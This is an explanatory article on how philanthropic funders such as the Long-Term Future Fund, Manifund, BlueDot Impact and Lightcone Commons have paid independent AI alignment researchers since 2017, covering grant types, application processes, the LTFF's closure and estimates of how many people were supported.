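# Philanthropic funding of independent AI alignment researchers

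## What does it mean to do alignment research on a grant?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and how to detect when they don't. Conceptual researchers rely mainly on argument and mathematics. They might try to define what it means for a machine to have a goal, or to prove when a system would seek power over its surroundings. Empirical researchers mainly run experiments on trained models. Most researchers of either kind work for AI companies, nonprofits or universities, but since about 2018 a few philanthropic funds have also paid individuals to do this research outside any institution.

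An independent alignment researcher is someone who does alignment research on a grant or on savings, with no employer or university directing the work. This definition excludes employees of AI companies and safety nonprofits, PhD students (including those on philanthropic scholarships), and fellows in mentored research programmes such as MATS, which places people under an experienced researcher for a fixed, paid term.

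People often move between these categories. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that made many small grants to individuals between 2017 and 2026, reported in late 2024 that usually more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort applied to it for grants of their own. Some arrangements fit more than one category. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), one of the LTFF's public grant reports, describes a two-year stipend for the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, half of it from the LTFF and half from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit.

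### Three uses of the money

An upskilling grant pays someone to learn the field or move into it before anyone expects research from them. *Career development and transition funding*, a programme of Coefficient Giving (the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), gives the example of a recent physics PhD who spends six months on a self-guided machine learning curriculum and some projects in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. BlueDot Impact, a British organization that runs AI safety courses, offers $20,000 to $200,000 for full-time moves into AI safety or biosecurity. Its *Career Transition Grants* reports that it had awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants by November 2026, an average of about $63,000.

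A research stipend pays a person's living costs while they pursue a research agenda. An early LTFF application form, excerpted in Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, invited individuals to spend a few months on an open problem and produce a few blog posts. Later stipends ran longer, such as the $60,000 that Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists for Adam Shimi to do a year of independent alignment research. The fund also meant that grant to help Shimi make a career transition, so even its own records don't clearly separate research stipends from upskilling grants.

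The remaining grants are small sums for a specific input. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes $1,500 that let Joshua Clymer rent processors for a first technical safety project, which tested whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks still follow them on hard ones. The resulting paper found that they mostly did not. The same report covers $40,000 for Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to work with outside writers on turning finished forum posts about steering language models into academic papers. BlueDot Impact makes the smallest grants, in large numbers. Its first 77 came to just over $50,000, and its post *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* puts the typical compute grant at a few hundred dollars. Its *Rapid Grants* page lists a total of $4.3 million across 1,362 grants by November 2026, about $3,200 each.

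Grouping compute grants, research stipends and upskilling grants together can mislead. People with jobs or university places can take compute grants, so 1,362 small grants do not mean 1,362 independent researchers. A missing paper also counts against a research stipend more than against an upskilling grant, which is more fairly judged by the work the person does a year or two later.

### From application to renewal

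A researcher who wants a year's stipend fills out an application that is short by the standards of academic grants. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, the page through which people applied to the LTFF, described a form that took less than an hour, for grants of $1,000 to $500,000. Coefficient Giving asks for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, with a half-page budget and CV. *Apply for funding*, from Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, has four required sections: the work, what the applicant would do with funding, the people involved, and logistics.

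Applicants see little of what happens after they apply. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organization, listed the stages in a comment on a forum complaint, *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*. One fund manager takes the application, questions the applicant and checks references. The other managers vote. The chair reviews the evaluation, external advisers look at it, and the chair gives the applicant a decision, subject to legal review. BlueDot Impact also interviews selected applicants for its transition grants.

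Decision times have varied a good deal. When EA Funds began accepting applications all year round in 2021, it aimed to decide most within 21 days and all within 42. Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. Some applicants waited much longer. In the thread where Parikh listed the stages, one LTFF applicant described a four-month wait, and Parikh agreed that a few very slow cases made the whole experience much worse. BlueDot Impact now quotes about two weeks for a transition grant and five days for a small one, while Coefficient Giving aims for six weeks.

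A researcher who is offered a grant signs a contract. Manifund, a charity whose platform lets donors and chosen experts fund individual projects, uses a standard one for every recipient. The July 2026 version of its *Grant Agreement* provides money for a stated purpose, and the recipient may not change the project substantially without written consent. The recipient must also return any unspent money, pay any tax due, and make the funded research public. The agreement does not create an employment relationship. Manifund reviews the project after the recipient signs and may still decline to pay. If it later judges progress unsatisfactory, it can stop the grant and reclaim the unspent money.

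So a grantee's freedom to set their own agenda has legal limits. How much these matter in practice probably depends on how the grant's purpose is worded, because "research on agent foundations" leaves far more room than a named experiment does.

Some grants reach the researcher through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for a person or project that is not a charity. The sponsor holds the money, pays salaries and expenses, files the tax returns and, according to Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. A sponsor is usually needed because the donor can give only to registered public charities. This restriction most often applies to private foundations and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends gifts). Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* lists independent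 researchers among the recipients it affects.

Ashgro, an American fiscal sponsor that specializes in AI safety, describes the grant-funded independent researcher as a typical client in its *FAQs*. It charges 5–10% of a project's revenue, or $4,500 to $9,000 on a $90,000 grant. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives 5–15% as the usual range across all fields. A project that Ashgro sponsors legally becomes part of Ashgro, and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro handles the accounts but does not direct the research, so a researcher can have an employer on paper and still work independently. Convergence Analysis, another sponsor, requires at least $100,000 of spending a year, which rules out many single stipends.

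A funder housed inside a charity can pay an individual without a sponsor, but the grant still requires legal work. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2026 closure announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, lists grants to individuals among the legally complex kinds that took up disproportionate time. In 2025, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* told individuals to allow extra time because EA Funds was handling requests from registered charities first.

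BlueDot Impact pays its small grants in a lump sum, while stipends from funders often come in blocks of six months or a year. Reporting is usually light. Manifund may ask for a progress report every six months and a final report, and recipients of BlueDot Impact's small grants owe a short report within 60 days of finishing. BlueDot Impact supervises its transition grantees more closely, requiring weekly updates and regular check-ins with a member of staff.

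Stipends come with no guarantee of renewal, so a researcher who wants to continue needs a new grant, and the work done on the last one becomes the main evidence for funding them again. The LTFF supported Logan Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months, according to Zhang and colleagues. Alexander Turner received $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, and in 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a full year. Not all of this funded independent work, since the 2022 money topped up a research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

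### Wentworth's guide

John Wentworth called independent research an awesome job in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He had quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and won his first grant about a year later. When he wrote the piece, he was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took about a day of his attention, and he got a decision in about a month. He chose his own problems and posted most of the results on LessWrong, a public forum where much of the field's discussion takes place.

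Wentworth explained that the single day is a little misleading, because reading, working out a strategy and writing it up in public came first. He guessed that this would take a few months for someone with his background. He passed on a rough model from Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, of how applicants for alignment research got funded. A few wrote an application that showed on its own that they understood the problem and had a real plan. Others had a reference from someone the managers trusted. The rest had shown their understanding and plan in public writing, which Wentworth thought was the most likely route for a newcomer. Habryka wished people would fill in the form as if they were emailing him.

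Wentworth also argued that alignment suits people outside institutions better than most fields do. He thought it lacked what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, a shared set of problems, methods and standards that researchers in a field can work from. In his view, researchers lacked both answers and a good way to pose the questions. If so, the field needs new framings more than it needs more people working within the existing ones. Someone who joins an established group will tend to adopt its framing, whereas an outsider is free to bring tools from other fields, as Wentworth did from systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics.

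Wentworth expected that alignment researchers would have to spend much of their time explaining why they had picked a problem at all. He compared them to writers on optics before Newton, each of whom, according to Kuhn, had to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

This argument is good, but it applies to few people. It depends on the field really lacking a paradigm, and it favours people who arrive with unusual knowledge and their own view. Wentworth acknowledged this, and quoted Shimi's observation that most people who try to take a new direction end up taking the same obvious one as everyone else. The argument is much weaker for empirical work, where a researcher needs computing power and often collaborators. Wentworth was also describing an arrangement that had worked for him.

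The practical details are now out of date. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that the LTFF complained of having too few good projects to fund. Applications then rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund accepted 19% of applications between May 2023 and March 2024, and it has since closed.

### Hits and counterfactuals

Most people who try to reframe a scientific field will fail, and funders know this. They justify the grants by hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares this to a venture capital firm backing many start-ups in the hope of profiting from the few that succeed. EA Funds, launching a successor to the LTFF in 2026, told donors to expect little or nothing from most grants and to count on an occasional big success. The idea also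 affected individual decisions. When one LTFF manager was very excited about an application and the others were lukewarm, the fund leaned towards funding it, on the theory that one person's enthusiasm is a better sign of a possible hit than everyone's mild approval.

In August 2023, for example, four people on Manifund's platform put $143,000 into starting Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. On that basis, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* values the original stake at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's programme of expert-directed grants had spent in total. But this valuation measures later fundraising, and a large grant reflects a funder's forecast that research will be valuable, made before most of the research exists. Hits-based giving is also hard for its funders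 to refute, because they expect a long run of failures even if the approach is sound.

The other idea is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. Bryce Cai, a start-up founder, received money from Coefficient Giving to cover living expenses while moving into technical AI safety. Cai planned to work through introductory projects but instead took an internship at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and now works there full-time. According to Coefficient Giving, Cai estimates that the move would have come several months later without the grant. If so, the grant added several months of work rather than a whole career.

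Some funders apply the test more strictly than others. Coefficient Giving may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support from elsewhere. BlueDot Impact asks what its money would change, but doesn't require that a move be impossible without it. Either way, any estimate of the grant's effect is a guess, usually made by the grantee or the funder, and both have reason to overestimate it. This uncertainty applies to Timaeus too. If another donor would have supplied its first $143,000 a month later, Manifund's donors only helped it start a month sooner.

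## Who has paid for this work since 2017?

When the LTFF began making grants in 2017, few other funders supported AI safety. Its first rounds went mostly to established organizations. In late 2018 a new team of managers took over and began making many speculative grants to individuals. Several other funders later paid individuals too, though most of these funders preferred organizations or people changing careers.

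### From organizations to individuals

The new team's March 2019 round illustrates the change. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the managers took applications for about a month, then reopened for two more weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. They made 21 grants worth $875,150 in total. Three organizations shared $250,000 of this: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Applied Rationality and Ought, a nonprofit that tried to apply alignment ideas to real products. The other 18 grants went to named people.

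Few of those people were independent alignment researchers. Their projects included a biosecurity summit, a forecasting platform and a series of videos about alignment. Alexander Turner was a PhD student, and Orpheus Lummis wanted to study before starting a PhD. Only three of the grants, totaling about a tenth of the money in the round, clearly paid for alignment research outside any institution. Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo each received $30,000 for "deconfusion" research, which tries to clarify basic concepts such as safe exploration. The fund planned to have MIRI researchers assess the results.

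Oliver Habryka, one of the new managers, explained the case for paying individuals when he recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, who had just left the research group AI Impacts. He argued that years of scarce funding had kept salaries in the field low. People whose jobs didn't work out had little to live on while they looked for something better, so they had to put short-term income ahead of learning and research. A grant would give McCaslin time to do research alone and try out at other organizations. The managers gave Ought relatively little because they thought it needed staff more than money.

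The same round ran into a legal problem that came up again when the fund closed. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the LTFF, had to approve each grant. It turned down a $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee, who wanted to prevent burnout among people working on risks to humanity's survival, because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew about the application funded the work instead.

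The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) spent $1.4 million in 2020 and, under a new team chaired by Asya Bergal, expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021. To help fund the increase, it applied for $1–1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process financed largely by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was another major donor. In 2023 it offered the LTFF two dollars for every dollar that others gave, up to $3.5 million. The LTFF therefore relied on large funders for much of its budget, even though many individuals turned to it as an alternative to them.

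This dependence mattered once money became scarce. At the end of 2022, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX eliminated a large donor, the LTFF raised its funding bar, the lowest expected value at which it would make a grant. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the fund would have rejected 28% of its grants from earlier that year under the new bar. They also appealed for donations, while applications kept rising.

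### How far Tallinn's money reached individuals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of the grants it has recommended, and almost all of them went to organizations. Its 2025 round had about 90 entries, three of which named a person doing research: John Wentworth ($258,000), David Lorell ($230,000) and James Payor ($202,000). The 2026 round had more than 110 entries, two of which named a researcher: Payor again ($207,000) and Petr Salaba ($26,000).

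Each of these grants went to an organization rather than straight to the researcher. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the LessWrong forum, received the money for Wentworth and Lorell, the Good Forever Foundation for Payor, and the Czech association Epistea for Salaba. An independent researcher could therefore get SFF money by finding a charity willing to receive it, but few did.

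Counting only grants to named individuals probably understates the total. The Eisenstat Research Program, which has one researcher's surname in its title, received $593,000 in 2025 and $500,000 in 2026 through MIRI and the fiscal sponsor Ashgro. In 2022, a project on proofs that alignment is impossible received $170,000 through the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship. It is hard to tell from a list of grants whether one person or a small team runs projects like these.

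Tallinn also paid a few people directly in 2024 through a separate committee. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, received an unconditional gift of $200,000. Haydn Belfield received $16,000 to top up a scholarship for work on the international governance of dangerous technologies. Neither grant paid for technical alignment research.

Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone Infrastructure ran in 2023, was a more direct route. Tallinn was the main funder, and there were about five evaluators. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, individuals and projects with no charity behind them could apply, and Hack Club Bank would act as fiscal sponsor where necessary. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund counted towards the $21.29 million it announced for late 2023. The SFF's list shows only about $11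 million in grants for that round, so it seems to omit Lightspeed's grants, including any to individuals.

Tallinn's largest contribution to independent researchers may have been indirect, through the LTFF. He gave it $675,000 in the first half of 2021, $1,417,000 in the second half and $692,000 in late 2023, all through the SFF. These grants total almost $2.8 million, or about 8% of all the money the LTFF granted in its lifetime. The LTFF's managers decided which applicants to support, including many who requested far less than a typical SFF grant.

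### Regrantors and career changes

In regranting, a donor gives an expert a budget and lets the expert decide which grants to make. The Future Fund, which FTX's founder financed, used this method in 2022, and Manifund began a regranting programme in 2023. Manifund's regrantors can pay individuals as well as charities, and Manifund says it will defer strongly to their judgement when it reviews a grant. Regrantors may also fund their own projects, but those grants receive closer scrutiny.

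An applicant to Manifund has to persuade only one regrantor, rather than a group of fund managers. For each grant, Manifund publishes the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons, so donors can assess each regrantor's record. It suggested that anyone who needed privacy apply to the LTFF, the SFF or Open Philanthropy instead.

A regrantor who wants to support individuals may still end up funding an organization. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, intended his budget for individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. He instead gave $25,000, about half of what remained, to Lightcone Infrastructure, explaining on Manifund that he thought its Berkeley campus, Lighthaven, was worth supporting. This donation alone doesn't show why the money was still unspent. Hobbhahn may have found too few suitable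 people or had too little time to look for them.

Coefficient Giving, by far the largest of these funders, mostly supports individuals at an earlier stage, through its career development programme. This programme and BlueDot Impact's transition grants overlap with the LTFF's upskilling grants. They are a less obvious replacement for the LTFF's research stipends, because someone who has worked alone on a conceptual agenda for three years isn't making a career transition.

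Coefficient Giving funds research organizations on a much larger scale than the LTFF funds its grantees. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit Coefficient Giving supports, runs on a $36 million grant. The LTFF's more than 820 grants over nine years came to just under $35 million in total.

### Why the LTFF closed

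The Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced in 2026 that they were stepping back and closing the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gave the reasons in the announcement and noted that the other managers might not agree with all of them.

One reason was that the LTFF was no longer so unusual. Parikh wrote that other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical AI safety, career transitions, policy and field-building. Donors were also working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies, and the LTFF's managers regularly advised new funds. This is good reason to think the field as a whole would not run short of funders, but it is weaker evidence about long research stipends for individuals, which Parikh didn't list among the areas others had filled.

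The LTFF's managers also spent most of their time on other work, either research or running organizations. Parikh thought this gave them better judgement than full-time grantmakers, who have little contact with the work itself and find it harder to back unfashionable ideas. But small grants take a lot of processing, which a dedicated staff does better, and the arrangement became harder to justify as the managers' other projects grew. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors fund projects together.

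The last reason was that many of the grants the managers had been most excited about, including those to individuals, also created the most legal risk for CEA. Parikh found himself choosing which grants to consider based on what CEA could handle. He called this a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, but not one he wanted to make himself. CEA had blocked Lee's grant seven years earlier for a similar reason. The more lasting loss may have been the grants that managers never proposed because they expected trouble, though nobody can count them.

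Parikh described the legal difficulties as a matter of preference, which the fund's successor would not necessarily share, and EA Funds and CEA were working on smoother procedures. The problem seems partly fixable, since fiscal sponsors already handle similar payments. Checking and paying 50 individuals would still cost more than sending the same sum to one charity.

Parikh argued against CEA appointing new managers under the LTFF name because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team would have started with a reputation it had not earned.

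The managers allocated about $2.8 million, three-quarters of the remaining money, to existing applicants and other projects of the kind the LTFF had supported, mostly through Lightcone Commons. They used the other $0.9 million or so to seed a new fund at CEA. Parikh wrote that this split let them spend the money without lowering their standards much.

Lightcone Commons waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since Habryka was on both sides. One commenter replied that a bigger problem than fees was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it. The same concern always applied to the LTFF, and moving the money to a new platform with some of the same people does little to change it.

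### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched CEA's new fund, the Transformative AI Fund, on the day the LTFF announced its closure. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time, and Parikh advises. It accepts applications all year from individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with new projects. Parikh had wanted to preserve a well-known place where individuals could apply without an introduction, and the new fund offers that.

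EA Funds, by contrast, thinks the field has too few organizations that can hire people and run projects. It expects a great deal of money to arrive soon, citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year in intended giving. It argues that only such organizations will be able to absorb the money. It thinks the field already has plenty of ways to find and develop people, such as upskilling grants. The fund therefore concentrates on helping founders get started, since a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens.

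An independent researcher can still apply. The fund expects most of its grants to be below $150,000, which would cover a year's stipend for many people. EA Funds acknowledges that applicants who wait too long for money may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. But a researcher who wants another year to think about agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed systems are, has a weaker case under this strategy than someone who wants to hire three people.

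The fund also started small. Its seed grant of about $1 million would pay for only about ten grants of $100,000, and EA Funds was trying to raise several times more. The fund declined to promise response times until it had a full team, but it promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and asked donors to judge it by them. The reports' breakdown by grant size should help show how much funding goes to individuals, given the fund's emphasis on founders.

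### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is closer to the old LTFF in its people but works quite differently. Donors hire or choose evaluators and follow as much of their advice as they like, with no single fund. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost using software developed for the SFF. Parikh and Habryka signed up as evaluators for the first round, as did Mowshowitz and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

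Lightcone Commons expected donors to give $15–25 million in that round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some LTFF managers still make grants part-time, each planned to contribute about $2 million.

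Funding for alignment research is less varied than the list of institutions that pay for it suggests. Tallinn has given to the SFF, Lightspeed, the LTFF, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Manifund and now Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz joined him in the SFF's 2026 round and supplied $198,000 of that year's $207,000 for Payor. A researcher who applies to four funders may be asking for money from the same two people each time, although different evaluators will read the application.

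Individuals almost anywhere can apply to Lightcone Commons, although it warns that it can rarely get money to Russia or India. If an individual's work counts as charitable, Lightcone Commons provides fiscal sponsorship, so the applicant no longer has to find a willing charity. Other applicants can still receive money from donors who don't need their grants to be charitable. The platform also imported recent LTFF and Manifund applications with the applicants' consent, so its first round included many of the small, early projects that the LTFF used to consider.

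Applications for the first round closed on August 23, 2026, with recommendations due around October 23. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the round's grants are final. Individuals were eligible, but that doesn't mean many will receive money. The SFF has used the same basic method for years, and in 2026 it named only two individual researchers. But Lightcone Commons started with different applicants and with evaluators who had spent years funding individuals at the LTFF.

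Evaluators' time may matter as much as their preferences. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that he and the other recommenders in SFF's 2026 round had more than 200 applications to consider even after a first filter. They were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the task, or less than nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more time than this, sometimes several times more, and still felt rushed. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can ignore applications outside their areas, which should let them look more closely at the rest. The danger for an unknown researcher is that no evaluator picks up the application.

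Donors can also give chosen people a budget for immediate grants between rounds. If the next round supports the same project, the first part of that money refills the budget. This brings back something like regranting. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) wondered in November whether the field had returned to the freewheeling style of 2022.

Max Harms planned to use Lightcone Commons for very small grants from the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people. Harms also awards prizes for existing research. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes, on top of $27,000 in July, for about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a method of changing an AI system's goals so that it accepts later updates to them.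 Harms hopes the prizes will become large and regular enough for researchers to aim for. For now, someone without a salary would need savings or another grant to live on until the prize arrived.

Much more money may be coming. Stan reported in September that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depended on two AI companies going public. Chen (2026) noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that one of them, Anthropic, had done so by late November. Mowshowitz doubts that much of the new wealth will reach small or unusual projects by default. He expects busy new donors to favour safe choices that are easy to explain, or to give their money to cautious institutions that all make the same mistakes.

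## How many people have been supported, with how much and for how long?

No funder publishes a count of the independent alignment researchers it has paid. A rough estimate from the LTFF's grant lists is that the fund has probably paid between 150 and 300 people since 2017 to do or learn technical alignment research (conceptual or empirical research, not policy work). In 2022 and early 2023, its busiest period, about 50 people were living on its grants at any one time.

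The published totals are simpler but less useful. Based on EA Funds' lifetime totals, the LTFF's roughly 820 grants averaged about $43,000. The fund paid $12.16 million in 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, averaging about $37,000 per grant. Over the next 11 months it paid $5.36 million in 141 grants, averaging about $38,000.

These averages resemble a modest salary partly by coincidence, because they combine very different grants. The 2022–23 list includes $401,537 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $316,000 for MATS, $250,000 for a large conference and $745 to help one person take part in a summer course. It also includes grants for a novel and several biosecurity projects.

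### A count for 2022 and early 2023

Bergal and colleagues give a name, a sum and a one-line summary for most of those 327 grants, which makes them the best source for a count. The total depends a good deal on whom we include. We count each person named as receiving money to do or learn technical alignment research, and count them only once. We exclude organizations, events, outreach, policy work, funding for degrees, and grants that covered only equipment, computing power or tuition.

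By that count, 87 people received a total of $3.63 million, about 30% of what the LTFF paid out in the period. The number of grants is also 87, but only by coincidence, since five people had more than one grant and three grants went to teams. The median grant was $26,000 and the mean was about $42,000, raised by a few large grants such as $180,000 for John Wentworth and $220,000 for Alexander Turner.

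Many cases are debatable. Alan Chan received $12,321 for a four-month research visit to the academic David Krueger, and Matt MacDermott received $24,000 for an extension of MATS, but it isn't clear that either was working without an institution. Excluding cases like these lowers the count to about 75, while including people whose grants bought only a computer, a course or some processing time raises it to about 95. People can also be counted twice if their names are recorded differently. Max Kaufmann, for example, had three grants worth $72,000, two of them listed under "Maximilian".

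The list also includes 25 to 30 anonymous grants for the same kind of work, worth about $860,000 in total. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly at all. About two-fifths of the listed grants went to technical alignment research by individuals, so if the unlisted ones were similar, they would add about 20 people. That makes roughly 135 people over the 16 months, and a reasonable range is 100 to 150. Some people may be counted twice, because an anonymous grantee could have received two grants or have another grant under their own name.

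Extending this to the LTFF's whole life takes more guesswork. Two-fifths of all its grants would be about 330, but the share was lower in earlier years. It was three of 21 in the March 2019 round, and about four of the 18 grants that Bergal, Habryka and colleagues list in *July 2021*. Repeat grants also become more common over a longer period, which lowers the number of people relative to grants. Joe Collman's $35,000 in July 2021 was his third grant in under two years, and Turner and Logan Smith each had at least four. Allowing for both effects gives something like 200 people, and a true number below 150 or above 300 would be surprising.

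A better estimate could start with EA Funds' *Grants Database*, a downloadable list of 1,591 grants made by all its funds between 2017 and 2025. Users can filter it by fund, date, grantee and size, but not by whether a grant paid someone's living costs, so a careful count would mean reading each entry and looking up what the person was doing at the time.

### Mostly six months at a time

Of the 87 grants, 55 state how long they were meant to last. Six months was the most common length.

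| Length | Grants | Median | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 months | 12 | $18,000 | $1,000 | $35,625 |
| 6 months | 23 | $29,000 | $4,524 | $167,480 (four people) |
| 12 months | 12 | $96,000 | $14,000 | $220,000 |

The other eight ranged from three weeks to two years.

The three-month grants mostly let people study or try something out. Simon Skade received $35,625 to study the alignment problem independently and publish what he learned, and Tomislav Kurtovic received $5,500 to build skills in machine learning and alignment. The six-month grants more often funded a defined piece of research. Tamsin Leake received $30,000 for work on formal alignment and agent foundations, and Joseph Bloom received $50,000 to work out how decision transformers, models trained to choose actions, produce their behaviour.

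Year-long grants paid more per month than six-month grants, with a median of about $8,000 compared with less than $5,000. This is probably partly because the LTFF was more willing to commit for a year to people it already knew, such as Wentworth and Turner. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chu Chen received $96,000 for a year of learning the field, as much as Garrett Baker received for a year of research. Some long grants were much smaller. Luca De Leo received $14,000 for a year of studying AI safety and working on related projects, and Zhengbo Xiang received $30,000, about $1,700 a month, for 18 months of learning and developing an agenda on corrigibility. These grants may have covered part-time work or low living costs, but the summaries rarely include these details.

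The 55 grants with a stated length totaled $2.76 million and paid for about 37 years of work, or roughly $74,000 per person per year. At that rate, the money for all individual technical work in the period, including the anonymous grants and a share of the unreported ones, would have paid for just under 70 years of work. Spread over 16 months, that is about 50 people at a time, well below the roughly 135 who received funding, because so many grants lasted six months or less.

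Only five of the 87 people received a second grant within the 16 months. This understates how long people were supported, since some had LTFF money before 2022 or after April 2023. For example, only part of Smith's two years of support falls in this period. Still, support seems to have normally lasted for a single stint of three to twelve months, and only rarely for several years.

### Manifund and BlueDot Impact

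Manifund's regrantors made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects by mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. On average, that is about $15,000 a grant and $25,000 a project. The number of grants is not a reliable measure of the number of people supported, because several regrantors often fund the same project. Five regrantors gave to Forethought, a research organization, and a project called "Fund thebes' model tinkering" received three grants.

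Manifund's index lists 146 of the grants, made between April 2025 and June 2026 and worth about $2 million. Few of them clearly paid for one person's time. The clearest are $38,000 for general career support, $32,000 for a three-month career change, $20,000 for someone to contribute full-time to Inspect, a software project, and about $21,000 for the model tinkering. Together these four are 5% to 6% of the money.

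Many other entries are research projects that may have included a stipend, such as $40,000 for "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". Counting all the small research projects as payment for individuals' time would raise the share to about 17%. The true figure is probably in between, since some of the money must have gone on computing or travel. Four organizations (Forethought, Lyptus Research, Lightcone Infrastructure and Apart Research) received about 38% of the money, so this programme has given much more to small organizations than to people working alone.

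BlueDot Impact has made far more grants than either fund, though only its 84 career transition grants are comparable to the LTFF's stipends. Nearly all its grants date from 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) found only 27 earlier ones of any kind. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its career transition programme over to BlueDot, which should make future grants of this type easier to count.

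### The grants missing from the lists

In July 2021, public reports became optional for people funded by the LTFF, and a sizeable minority have opted out since. Zhang and colleagues report that 25 grantees asked for anonymity between May 2023 and March 2024, and another 13 asked for no report at all. Together they made up 27% of the fund's grantees and received a quarter of its money.

Some grantees had good reasons for anonymity, such as personal privacy or research that could be dangerous if published. Linchuan Zhang, one of the LTFF's managers, came to suspect that others just found it annoying to have their funding on record. He thought their preference was understandable but left everyone else less informed. At least one other manager disagreed with his growing doubts about anonymous grants.

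Other funders disclose much less. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, says it has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. Manifund estimates its total giving at $47 million, but can itemize only 9% of that. Public records don't show how many of its grants went to individuals.

A public record doesn't always show who paid, either. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues list $50,000 for six months of Wentworth's research in *December 2021*, but the LTFF had passed the request to a private donor because it thought such open-ended work might fall outside what a charity could fund. Records can also obscure who received the money. James Payor's SFF grant was made through another organization, so a search of the SFF's list by recipient would miss him.

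Some listed grants were never paid, or were paid in a different amount. Three grantees withdrew from LTFF grants worth $102,000 in late 2021, and Dan Hendrycks never took up a $10,000 grant from July 2021. In October 2026 the SFF withdrew a recommendation for Wentworth three days after announcing it, because of public statements he had made. He no longer appears on its list for that round, although he had already received an earlier, faster grant. One LTFF report gives two figures for the same person's work on prediction markets, $71,000 in the text and $138,000 in the table.

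Manifund built Trace, a public database that combines scattered donation records. *Announcing Trace* reports more than 4,500 AI safety grants from over 700 funders, worth $2.8 billion and going back to 2003. Trace is good for finding out who funded an organization but less reliable for counting independent researchers. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the labels for areas of work and may have made mistakes, and that some of the totals for secretive funders are guesses. Trace also draws on EA Funds' own records, so it isn't an independent check on the LTFF's figures.

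Recent data can also change quickly, so any count for 2026 is provisional. In mid-October, the LTFF's public database showed $0.3 million of grants for 2026. Two weeks later it showed $0.69 million, after EA Funds added seven grants from the start of the year. EA Funds' chart of payments showed $1.52 million.

### Their share of the field

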